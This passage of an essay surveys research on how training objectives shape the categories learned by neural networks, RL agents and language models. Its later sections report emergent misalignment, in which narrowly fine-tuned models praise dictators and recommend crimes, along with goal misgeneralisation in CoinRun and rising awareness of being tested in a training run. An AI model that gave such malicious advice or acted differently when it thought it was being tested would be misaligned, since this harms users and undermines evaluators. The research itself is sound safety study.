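As a defender of the structure-first view can point out, doctors wanted to treat cancer all along, and researchers discovered a fact about which tumours the drug can kill. But doctors also gained a more specific purpose, choosing patients for a particular drug. Tumours with a little HER2 already existed when pathologists were reporting them as negative, and their HER2 became a reason to treat them differently only when someone made a drug that could use it. If that drug had needed twice as much HER2 to work, doctors would have had reason to draw the line higher, even though the tumours were the same.

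## Neural networks trained on different objectives

Engineers can train two copies of a neural network on the same examples with different objectives. The equivalent experiment is impossible with people, since nobody can raise two identical doctors, one to prescribe a new drug and the other to prescribe the old one.

The simplest objective is classification, in which the network must assign each image to a class. An image passes through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers called *activations*. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If a layer maps two images to the same point, no later layer can distinguish them.

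### What happens to differences inside a class

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven standard image datasets. As engineers often do, they kept training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images. During this final phase, the points representing images of the same class in the last layer before the decision drew together until they almost coincided. They called this *neural collapse*.

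The variation among the points has two parts:

Σ(total) = Σ(between classes) + Σ(within classes)

Collapse means that the second part shrinks towards zero. The class averages move too. They end up equally far from the centre, with the same angle between every pair, and that angle is the widest possible for the number of classes. For C classes, its cosine is

−1 / (C − 1)

Two classes therefore end up on opposite sides of the centre, and four classes form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest average.

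Suppose a network learns only to tell smooth berries from rough ones. After full collapse, its last layer has one point for smooth and one for rough, and has lost colour and size. If it instead learns a separate label for each of the eight kinds, it keeps all three dimensions in the sense that it can tell every kind apart. But the eight points are equally far apart, just as the labels treat all eight kinds as equally different. Two berries that differ only in size are no closer than two that differ in everything. Watanabe got the same result by counting predicates.

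Real networks often fall short of full collapse, the outcome that seems to match the strong form of the relevance-first view. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found collapse on training images but not on new ones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that collapse may not occur in standard training. According to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, measurements of both artificial networks and the inferior temporal cortex do not support the idea that each class shrinks to a single point.

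*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that collapse can spread over several of the final layers, and proposes a change to the training objective that preserves some variation within each class. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. Finer information may therefore survive there. When collapse is complete, the points for C classes occupy only C − 1 dimensions, as *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) explains. Two classes would then occupy one dimension, which is close to the 1.09 that Rubruck and colleagues measured in networks trained on a single feature.

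Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, compared how useful a network's layers are when conditions change. They kept trained networks fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from one layer at a time. In one test, the colours of handwritten digits no longer matched the digits as they had in training. In ResNets, a common type of network, the best earlier layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate than the last layer on this test, and 1.6 to 6.3 points more accurate on three other sets of images. In vision transformers, which have a different design, the best earlier layer ranged from 1.3 points more accurate than the last to 0.2 points less accurate.

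The classifiers for both layers learned from many examples of the new conditions, so the earlier layers of the ResNets had evidently kept useful information that the last layer had lost or obscured. This is only indirect evidence about differences within a class, because the labels were the same as before. A direct test would be to train a network to tell smooth berries from rough ones, then try to read colour from each layer. If colour were still easy to read from a middle layer, an engineer who needed colour could build on that layer without retraining the whole network.

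### Eight broad classes against a thousand

Collapse suggests that a network trained on only a few broad classes should form a crude representation. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested this using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained some networks on the original categories and others on between 2 and 64 broad classes. Within each comparison, the networks had the same design, training procedure and set of about a million images, and differed only in their labels and number of outputs. A label from eight equally common classes carries three bits of information, and a label from a thousand carries almost ten.

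Mehta and Bonner made the broad classes using a network that somebody else had trained. They found the direction along which its representations of the photographs varied most, then split the photographs at the median along that direction to get two classes. A second split, along the direction with the next most variation, made four classes, and a third made eight. They used the older network only to assign labels, and the new networks started from random connections.

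They then compared the networks with brains and with people's judgements by *representational similarity analysis*. This method measures how much the network's patterns of activity differ for each pair of images, and does the same for the brain. If the pairs that differ most in the network also tend to differ most in the brain, the two are well aligned. The comparison doesn't require matching individual units to neurons.

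The brain data came from eight people and two macaques. Networks trained on as few as eight classes aligned with high-level visual cortex at least as well as the network trained on 1,000. Training made little difference to alignment with early visual cortex, and an untrained network best matched the macaques' primary visual cortex.

Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with human judgements using about 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. The eight-class network was clearly closer to people than the 1,000-class network. It was better for 82% of the 1,854 kinds of object, and its average score was higher in every broad group, such as animals, food and vehicles. It also scored higher than every widely used pretrained network in the comparison, including some trained on far more data, although Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences statistically.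 Networks trained on broad classes with about 1% of the images still came closer to people's judgements than the 1,000-class network trained on all of them.

Training on broad labels did more than remove detail. When Mehta and Bonner reduced the 1,000-class network to its few most important dimensions, it was still less well aligned than the networks trained on broad labels. All the networks had the same design and were trained on the same images, but the different labels changed which things they placed near each other. This is good evidence for the weak form of the relevance-first view.

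But when Mehta and Bonner split the photographs into broad classes by the main differences between their raw pixels, such as brightness, the resulting networks matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did. Pixels have structure too, but evidently not the kind that matters for this comparison. A structure-first account therefore has to specify which description of the world contains the clusters, a problem much like the one Goodman raised about similarity.

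### Where the broad classes came from

The main labels came from pretrained networks, which is a serious complication. These included AlexNet, which had learned the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and CLIP, which had learned to match images with text people had written. A label from eight classes carries only three bits, but a great deal of human knowledge went into deciding which photographs would share it. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that the number of bits limits the information in the label but not the knowledge used to create the classes.

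The researchers therefore made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. A language model assigned each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories to one of these classes, and the researchers checked and corrected the results. They also tried broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy.

| Source of the broad classes | Alignment with human high-level visual cortex | Alignment with human similarity judgements |
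|---|---|---|
| CLIP, eight classes | At least as high as with 1,000 classes | Higher than with 1,000 |
| Handmade, eight classes | No significant difference from 1,000 | Higher than with 1,000 |
| WordNet, 2 to 57 classes | Higher than with 1,000 only at 57 classes | Higher than with 1,000 from ten classes upwards |

The handmade labels show that a pretrained network isn't necessary, but they still depend on human knowledge. Mehta and Bonner chose the three distinctions because earlier research had found that they organise the visual cortex, so it is less surprising that the resulting networks resembled it. People also had to know what each ImageNet category was to label it natural or large. The WordNet results suggest that there is nothing special about having eight classes, and that the choice of classes matters as well as their number.

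The result also depends on how alignment is measured. When the researchers reweighted each network's features to predict brain activity, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes but matched it only with 32. A network can also score well by getting the broad arrangement right, even if it can't tell a beagle from a terrier, because most pairs in a varied collection are as different as a gorilla and an engine. Mehta and Bonner accept that people must learn many finer distinctions in some other way.

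They suggest that signals from reward, or from brain areas that respond to broad categories, could give the visual cortex such coarse guidance. If so, an animal might get much of its visual organisation from a few simple purposes. But these networks learned from correct labels on every image, so the results don't establish whether an occasional reward would be enough.

### When finer labels help

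Mehta and Bonner judged networks by how closely they resembled people and monkeys. An engineer who only wants to separate animals from vehicles will care more about accuracy. She could train the network on those two labels, or on finer ones, such as cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and then add up its outputs for each broad class.

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, compared these strategies in small networks using images of handwritten Japanese characters. With few training examples, both networks learned the training images almost perfectly, but the one trained on finer labels did better on new images. With many examples, training on the two broad labels gave better results, because the small networks had trouble learning all the finer distinctions and this began to hurt their performance on the broad one.

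Whether finer labels helped also depended on how the broad classes divided the images. A network can separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks by detecting paws and wheels, without telling cats from dogs. But to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, it has to tell cats from dogs. Pirovano and colleagues call the first kind of task high in *boundary redundancy*, because finer labels would require boundaries that the broad task does not need. Finer labels never helped in a task of the first kind, but consistently helped in a task of the second.

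In the mixed wood, separate names for all eight kinds of berry could therefore hinder a forager who needs only food, but finer names might help her if edibility depended on the combination of colour and skin. Whether extra distinctions hinder a learner depends on its capacity and experience, and on whether the categories it needs for its purpose match the clusters in the data.

### Stretching the space near a boundary

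Neural collapse concerns images that a network already classifies perfectly. Many real classes overlap, so even an ideal learner would be unsure about the cases in between. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) works out what a network should do with such cases.

They began with the usual training objective for classifiers and proved that minimizing it means preserving as much information as possible about the category. They assumed that the activations are slightly noisy, so two inputs with nearly the same activations are easy to confuse. Confusing two clearly smooth berries does little harm, but confusing two berries near the boundary does much more, because a small difference in skin there changes the odds that a berry is good. An ideal network should therefore spread inputs out near the boundary and squeeze them together elsewhere.

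A quantity called *Fisher information* measures how quickly something changes as one moves through a space. Let *x* be how rough a berry's skin is and *p*(*x*) the probability that a berry with that skin is bad. If *p*′(*x*) is the rate at which this probability changes, the Fisher information about the category is

F(*x*) = *p*′(*x*)² / [*p*(*x*)(1 − *p*(*x*))]

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal showed that, in a wide network, the sensitivity of the activations should follow this quantity. If *p* rises along the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), the formula reduces to F = *p*(1 − *p*), and the square root of F gives the relative sensitivity to a small change in skin.

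| Chance that the berry is bad | F | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The network should be about five times as sensitive at the boundary between two categories as where one category is 99% likely. When one category varies more than the other, sensitivity peaks slightly to one side of the boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal checked the theory on artificial data and on handwritten digits, and the trained networks broadly matched it.

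This is learned categorical perception. Goldstone found it in people, but Folstein and colleagues and Andrews and colleagues did not. The theory may still be right about an ideal learner whose only purpose is to name the category. People who sort shapes in a laboratory for an hour also use their vision for many other purposes, and they would lose useful information if they came to see everything with the same label as more alike.

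### Agents that ignore the background

A classifier is trained with the correct label for every image, while an agent that learns from reward gets only a score and has to work out which parts of what it sees affect it. Some agents are meant to avoid this problem by learning to predict everything. DreamerV3, a widely used agent, builds an internal model of its surroundings and practises in it. The model is trained partly by reconstructing the images the agent receives, which would encourage a driving agent of this kind to model the leaves on the trees as well as the traffic lights.

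Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, replaced the reconstruction with an objective based on bisimulation, which groups situations that lead to the same rewards and the same later groups. Their agent, VIBES, compresses what it has seen into an internal state. In simplified form, training increases the average of

log [P(next state | current state, action) / P(next state | full history, action)] + log P(reward | current state, action)

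The first term compares two predictions of the agent's next internal state, one made from its current state alone and one from everything it has seen. The average of this term is at most zero, and it is negative if the current state has lost information that would help predict the next one. The second term rewards the agent for keeping whatever predicts reward. Neither term requires the agent to remember the background.

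Freed and colleagues tested the agents on six simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. Videos played in the background, the agent's body changed colour and the camera moved. The table gives each task's average score over five runs, with background videos the agents had not seen in training.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| VIBES design, trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
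| HRSSM, the best earlier method tested | 599 |
| VIBES | 701 |

The most useful comparison is between the second and fourth rows, because those agents differ mainly in their objective. Ignoring the background raised the average score by almost 300 points, though it didn't help in every task. On the walking task, the version that reconstructed images scored 639 and VIBES scored 574.

To find out what VIBES had learned, the researchers played the same movements of a robot arm in front of different videos. The internal states changed with the arm's position and hardly at all with the video. The agent also treated two situations as nearly the same if rotating the arm and its target by the same angle turned one into the other. The situations look different but require the same movements, so this is acquired equivalence based on what the agent has to do.

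In a second set of tasks, a robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of a still photograph of a room. DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, and neither difference was statistically significant. But the two agents represented the scenes differently. When the researchers took a moment from the cube task and found the five moments in other attempts that each agent represented most similarly, 41% of DreamerV3's had the same background, compared with 8% for VIBES. A representation unaffected by the background would give about 1%.

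DreamerV3 had enough capacity to represent the room, since the version in this test had about three times as many adjustable connections as VIBES, and a still background is easier to model than a video. Freed and colleagues also point out that their objective doesn't itself require an agent to discard anything, since an agent that remembered everything could satisfy it perfectly. The pressure to forget comes from the limited capacity of the internal state, as in the berry calculations.

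An agent that keeps only what its present reward requires is badly prepared for a new reward. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES would have to relearn its representation if the reward changed. The forager who remembered each bush only as good or bad to eat from would have the same problem. If someone began to reward the robot for recognising rooms, DreamerV3 would start with an advantage over VIBES.

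### When the reward fits two distinctions

VIBES can ignore the background because it is unrelated to reward. The problem is harder when two features both predict reward throughout training but the designer cares about only one of them.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, where the level ended, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still jumped over the obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new situation, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designer intended.

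The designers had rewarded the agents for getting the coin. But every time an agent reached the coin it also reached the end, so the reward never depended on which of the two it was pursuing. In the clustered wood, a forager who had met only the two common kinds of berry would be in the same position. She could pick smooth berries or red ones and do equally well, until she came across a red, rough one. In both cases the reward is the criterion of relevance, but both distinctions fit it equally well, so which one is learned must depend on something else, such as which is easier to learn.

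Langosco and his colleagues found a similar result with colour and shape. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents tended to go to the gem. Reynolds's two pigeons could also go by either colour or shape, and one had settled on colour and the other on shape.

The obvious remedy is to include some levels that separate the two features. When the researchers placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. But if these levels are very rare, ordinary training barely penalizes an agent for ignoring them. Suppose the coin is worth one unit and is away from the end in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin there, loses an average of only 0.001 units per level.

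In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues examined a training objective that addresses this. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. For the agent that runs to the end, regret is zero on 999 levels and one on the last. If training aims to reduce the largest regret instead of raising the average score, that one level matters most. The researchers proved that an agent that comes close enough to this objective can't misgeneralise in the way they defined. In simulated mazes, methods that sought out high-regret levels were more robust than ordinary training, although they did not always find the ideal solution.

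This remedy still needs some levels that separate the two features. If the coin is at the end of every level an agent could train on, the agent has no regret whichever feature it follows. These results limit the relevance-first view because, as in a learning trap, the learner's categories depend on the consequences it experiences. The designer's purpose affects those categories only if at least one of those consequences depends on it.

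### Whether different objectives lead to the same place

Neural networks provide a strong argument for the structure-first view. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as networks get larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even when the networks have different objectives or learn from different kinds of data. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis* because they believed the networks were converging on a model of the reality behind the data.

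Huh and his colleagues measured agreement between two networks by comparing neighbours. For each image, they listed the most similar images (ten, say) according to each network and counted how many were on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do a wider range of tasks agreed with each other more. The researchers also compared vision networks with language models, using pictures and their captions, and found that better language models agreed more with the vision networks. The highest score in that comparison was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and they left open whether this was a lot or a little.

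One explanation Huh and his colleagues gave for this convergence is that few representations are good for many tasks at once, so networks that have to do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Similarly, foragers with different sets of three goals could end up with the same eight classes. On this explanation, convergence depends on the range of the networks' purposes as well as the structure of the world. Huh and his colleagues accepted that systems built for a narrow purpose might not converge at all.

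Later evidence is mixed. In 2025, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner reported that vision networks with different designs and objectives share some dimensions, and that these shared dimensions are the ones that best match the human brain. This supports the hypothesis and suggests that the convergence extends beyond machines. But the same year, Laure Ciernik, Lorenz Linhardt and colleagues found that how similar two networks appear depends on the images used to compare them. Similarities between networks trained on unlabeled images held up better across image sets than similarities between networks trained to classify, so the objective still mattered.

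Measures of similarity between networks may exaggerate convergence. In 2026, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that common measures rise with the size of the networks even when their representations have no more in common. Once they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but the same things were still close neighbours across networks. A picture of a robin may therefore be near pictures of other robins in most capable networks, while birds as a group are closer to fish in some and to aeroplanes in others.

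Mehta and Bonner's comparison is better controlled than most of these, because their networks had the same design and the same images. All of the networks learned successfully, yet those trained with eight broad labels arranged the same objects differently from those trained with 1,000 narrow ones. This doesn't refute the hypothesis of Huh and his colleagues, which concerns large networks with much broader objectives. A fair test would be to train several large networks on the same images, give each a broad set of tasks that overlaps as little as possible with the others, and check whether the networks become more alike as the number of tasks increases.

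## Language models and agents: what prediction and reward each teach

A language model comes closer than an image classifier to having a very broad set of tasks, although its first training has a single objective. Developers give the network an enormous amount of text and train it to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Training reduces the average of

−log₂ P(next token | text so far)

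The model's loss is one bit if it gave the actual next token a probability of 50%, two bits for 25%, and zero for 100%.

### What predicting text rewards

Suppose that a model reads many stories about people eating berries. After a rough berry, the story continues with "ill" 90% of the time and "fine" 10% of the time. After a smooth one, it is the other way round, and both kinds of story are equally common. A model that ignores skin can do no better than 50% for each word, which costs one bit. A model that takes skin into account pays 0.47 bits on average, so it saves 0.53. In general, a distinction D lowers the average loss by

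(how often D applies) × I(next token; D | the rest of the text)

If such a story comes up once in a million tokens, the saving is only about half a millionth of a bit per token, but training still rewards it.

Prediction therefore rewards almost any distinction that changes what people write, whether or not it is useful for anything else. A sarcastic writer continues a sentence differently from a sincere one, and a villain in a novel gives different advice from a doctor. With so many small reasons to tell things apart, a model should end up with fine categories, just as a forager with many goals needs categories fine enough to serve them all. But if nobody ever mentions that some bushes have ridged stems, predicting text gives a model no reason to learn it, because the model is trained on what people write, not on the world itself.

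The model may also keep distinctions that do not affect the next token. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on sequences from processes with hidden states. An ideal predictor of such a sequence keeps a running estimate of how likely each hidden state is. The researchers found these estimates in the networks' activations, including information about the entire future of the sequence. Two beginnings can give the next token the same probabilities but make different continuations likely later.

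### A narrower criterion

Developers then train the model further, in a stage called *fine-tuning*. Some fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but on a small set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward, which may depend on how highly people rate an answer or on whether a program passes its tests. A 500-token example answer gives the model 500 tokens to predict, while a pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information about a whole answer. Two programs that both pass earn the same reward, however much they differ. Raters use a broader criterion, since they respond to tone and length as well as accuracy, but it still leaves out most of what distinguishes one text from another.

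Fine-tuning on a narrower criterion does not necessarily erase the many distinctions a network already makes, because the reward does not penalize the harmless ones.

### How language models' categories compare with people's

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories. The categories came from classic experiments by Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. For each item, the researchers took the model's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the embeddings into as many clusters as people had categories.

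On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings, the clusters scored about 0.45 with embeddings from the input layer and about 0.55 with each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable connections, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it occurs with, did about as well as many modern models. Much of the agreement on broad categories may therefore come from simple patterns of which words appear together.

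The models did worse at matching people's ratings of how good an example each item is of its category. Shani and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, such as "bird", and correlated the results with those ratings. With input-layer embeddings, BERT reached a correlation of 0.38, but most models of the type that now generates text stayed below 0.15. However, this method measures only the distance between embeddings. A model might still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the better example of a bird.

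Shani and colleagues also concluded that language models compress information more efficiently than people do. They gave each grouping C of the items X a score, where lower is better:

I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its group)

The models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories. But the researchers measured the distances in the second term in the model's own space, and k-means chooses clusters to make those distances small, so human categories were bound to be at a disadvantage on that term.

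The score also leaves out purposes, because Shani and colleagues had no counterpart to the information bottleneck's Y and used closeness within each group instead. Human colour words scored well when Zaslavsky and colleagues specified a purpose, so "furniture" and "clothing" may look inefficient only because this score ignores what people do with chairs and dresses.

In a more recent comparison, *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected the examples that 105 models gave for various categories. In the 14 categories with full human data, the most popular answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's. The effective number of different answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people, though 92% of the models' votes went to answers that some person had also given. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because each model's vote was its most frequent answer, while each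 person gave the first answer that came to mind.

*Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found a similar pattern in word associations. Every model's responses varied less than those of 100 people, even at settings that made the models choose words more randomly. Later training may be partly responsible. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) found that models trained to suit people's preferences generally showed less conceptual diversity than versions trained only to follow instructions. Narrower answers don't necessarily mean that a model has lost distinctions, since a model that always names a robin when asked for a bird may still be able to tell many birds apart.

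Models resemble people least on abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared what people and 21 models base the meaning of such concepts on. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37 on average, while the estimated ceiling for agreement among people was about 0.97. Larger and more capable models were not reliably closer to people, so scale alone may not close the gap.

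### New features or old ones with new weights

To find out whether fine-tuning creates distinctions or changes how much a model uses old ones, researchers compare its activations before and after. They describe each pattern of activity as a sum of a few *features*, directions in the space of activations that often correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. A *crosscoder* learns one shared list of features for two models, with a separate strength for each model. If *b* is a feature's strength in the original model and *c* its strength in the fine-tuned one, researchers can calculate

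½ × [1 + (*c* − *b*) / max(*b*, *c*)]

A result of 1 means that the feature appears only in the fine-tuned model, and 0.5 means that it is equally strong in both.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this measure can be badly misleading. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, before and after training for conversation. A common type of crosscoder identified 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the conversational version, but most were not specific to it. This crosscoder penalises strong features, which can push a feature that is weak in the original model to zero. It can also describe the same thing differently in the two models. It might list "red and smooth" as a new feature when the original model already represented the same berries with separate "red" and "smooth" features.

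A different type of crosscoder largely avoided these errors and still found features specific to the conversational model. Some responded to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. The researchers added the more specific half of these features to the original model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the conversational model. This removed 50% of the difference in predictions for the first few words of an answer, compared with 6% when they added the less specific half.

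These features matter, but they may not be new distinctions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot tell apart a feature that fine-tuning created and an old one that now responds in different situations. A model that has read millions of conversations could easily have recognised false statements before anyone trained it to correct them.

The type of fine-tuning seems to affect how much changes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of the same models on the same mathematical problems. One copy learned to imitate worked solutions, and the other got a reward for correct final answers. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, were as follows:

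| Test | Before fine-tuning | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| Science (SciQ) | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

Imitation produced many features that seemed specific to the new model and dropped many old ones, while reward changed far fewer. This suggests that a narrower criterion, such as a reward for the final answer, does not always make a model forget more. A model imitating a worked solution has to match every word, but a model rewarded for the final answer can keep using whatever already works. However, Shi and colleagues used the kind of crosscoder that wrongly identified features as new in Gemma, so the counts of new features are uncertain.

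Shi and colleagues also found a small set of features, 50 in one model and 16 in another, that were more active when reward-trained models succeeded on general questions that the original models had failed. Switching these features off made the reward-trained models fail between 14% and 46% of those questions. Turning them up in the original models corrected between 12.5% and 56%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the knowledge but did not use it. The choice of questions weakens this conclusion. The test used only questions that the original models had got wrong and the reward-trained models had got right, so any change in scores had to be a gain for the original models and a loss for the reward-trained ones. Changing multiple-choice answers at random would also correct some of them.

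*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can give models new reasoning abilities or only sharpen existing ones, depending on the rest of their training. Models that were more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts before reinforcement learning also did better after it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

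The training data required only a narrow change, but the model's behaviour changed along a much broader dimension. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that dimension inside GPT-4o. They learned 2.1 million features using text from the model's original training, then checked which became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. From 1,000 candidates, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.

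The strongest feature responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character when it predicts text. Strengthening one bad character makes all the bad advice in the new training data more likely, along with the character's other behavior. According to the summary in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Anna Soligo and her co-workers argue that training produces the broad change because it is easier to find than a narrow one.

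Reward can have the same effect as examples. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers, it also became broadly misaligned, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. A reward is a single number and doesn't describe a villain, so the model probably drew on a character it could already represent.

Other models give similar results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. In one model trained on harmless answers, turning up a single feature made 62% of its answers misaligned. Turning up randomly chosen features almost never did this. The researchers traced the important features to web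 pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did, so the form of the examples evidently matters as well as their subject.

A stronger test is to find the broad dimension before any bad training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical answers to read, with an instruction that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The differences in activation pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding activity along them to the model before fine-tuning also produced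 misaligned answers.

This is good evidence that the model already had a dimension that the narrow training could use. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the training may have failed altogether rather than become narrow. The starting model had also already been trained to follow instructions, and the dimension could date from that stage. In Nadaf's model, insecure code did not cause more misaligned answers than the same code in an educational setting, the comparison that made the original discovery so striking.

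Some of the reported effects may be fragile. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned model with about 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also initially reported very fast recovery, but attributed it largely to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. The paper found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) points out that a model could behave badly because fine-tuning strengthened a bad persona or because fine-tuning weakened the effects of earlier training in good behaviour. The model would be using distinctions it already had in both cases, but engineers would need different methods to prevent the bad behaviour.

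Further training can also strengthen a distinction that nobody meant to teach. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that recognition of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. These figures depend on what the model writes while it reasons. It may have recognised tests all along and become more likely to mention them, or it may have written longer reasoning, which gave it more chances to mention them. A general improvement in understanding instructions could also have helped it notice that a scenario was artificial. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by decoding the difference between tests and real use from the model's activations before and after the run.

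### Whether human categories depend on human values

These findings bear on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the boundaries of many human categories depend on what people value. Doctors who know everything about the brain of a patient who will never wake up may still disagree about whether she is alive in the sense that matters. A learner with other values would have no reason to draw the line where people do. Ordinary examples might not reveal the problem, since many boundaries fit them equally well. Yudkowsky warned that a system that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people might count tiny molecular models of smiles as happiness.

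The best reply is that a learner can know what distinctions people make without caring about them. People have written a great deal about death, cruelty and happiness, and a model that predicts their writing has to learn how they use those words. Emergent misalignment provides some support for this. Flawed code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators share little vocabulary, but people disapprove of all three, and training a model on one makes it more likely to produce the others. The model may be grouping them by the kind of character who would produce them, but that grouping also depends on human judgements.

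Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it concerns what a system does with its categories. A model could represent exactly what people mean by happiness and still have learned to pursue smiles, as in goal misgeneralisation. There would be strong evidence against his claim about learning if models that weren't rewarded for sharing human values reliably classified new borderline cases as people do, especially cases where physical resemblance suggested a different answer. Matching people on familiar cases would be much weaker evidence, because the answers may be in the training text.

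### Whether many learners find the same categories

Alignment researcher John Wentworth has defended a more optimistic idea, the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which is that many different learners will find the same categories because of how the world is organised. This goes further than the evidence that large networks' representations converge, since it should also apply to very dissimilar learners.

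Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's categories must be translatable into another's. They assume that both learners make the same predictions about what they observe, but may explain it with different hidden variables. In the simplest exact case, take two parts of the observations, X₁ and X₂, and a variable Λ that meets these conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

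Λ = *f*(X₁) = *g*(X₂)

The first condition means that once you know Λ, neither part gives further information about the other. The second means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

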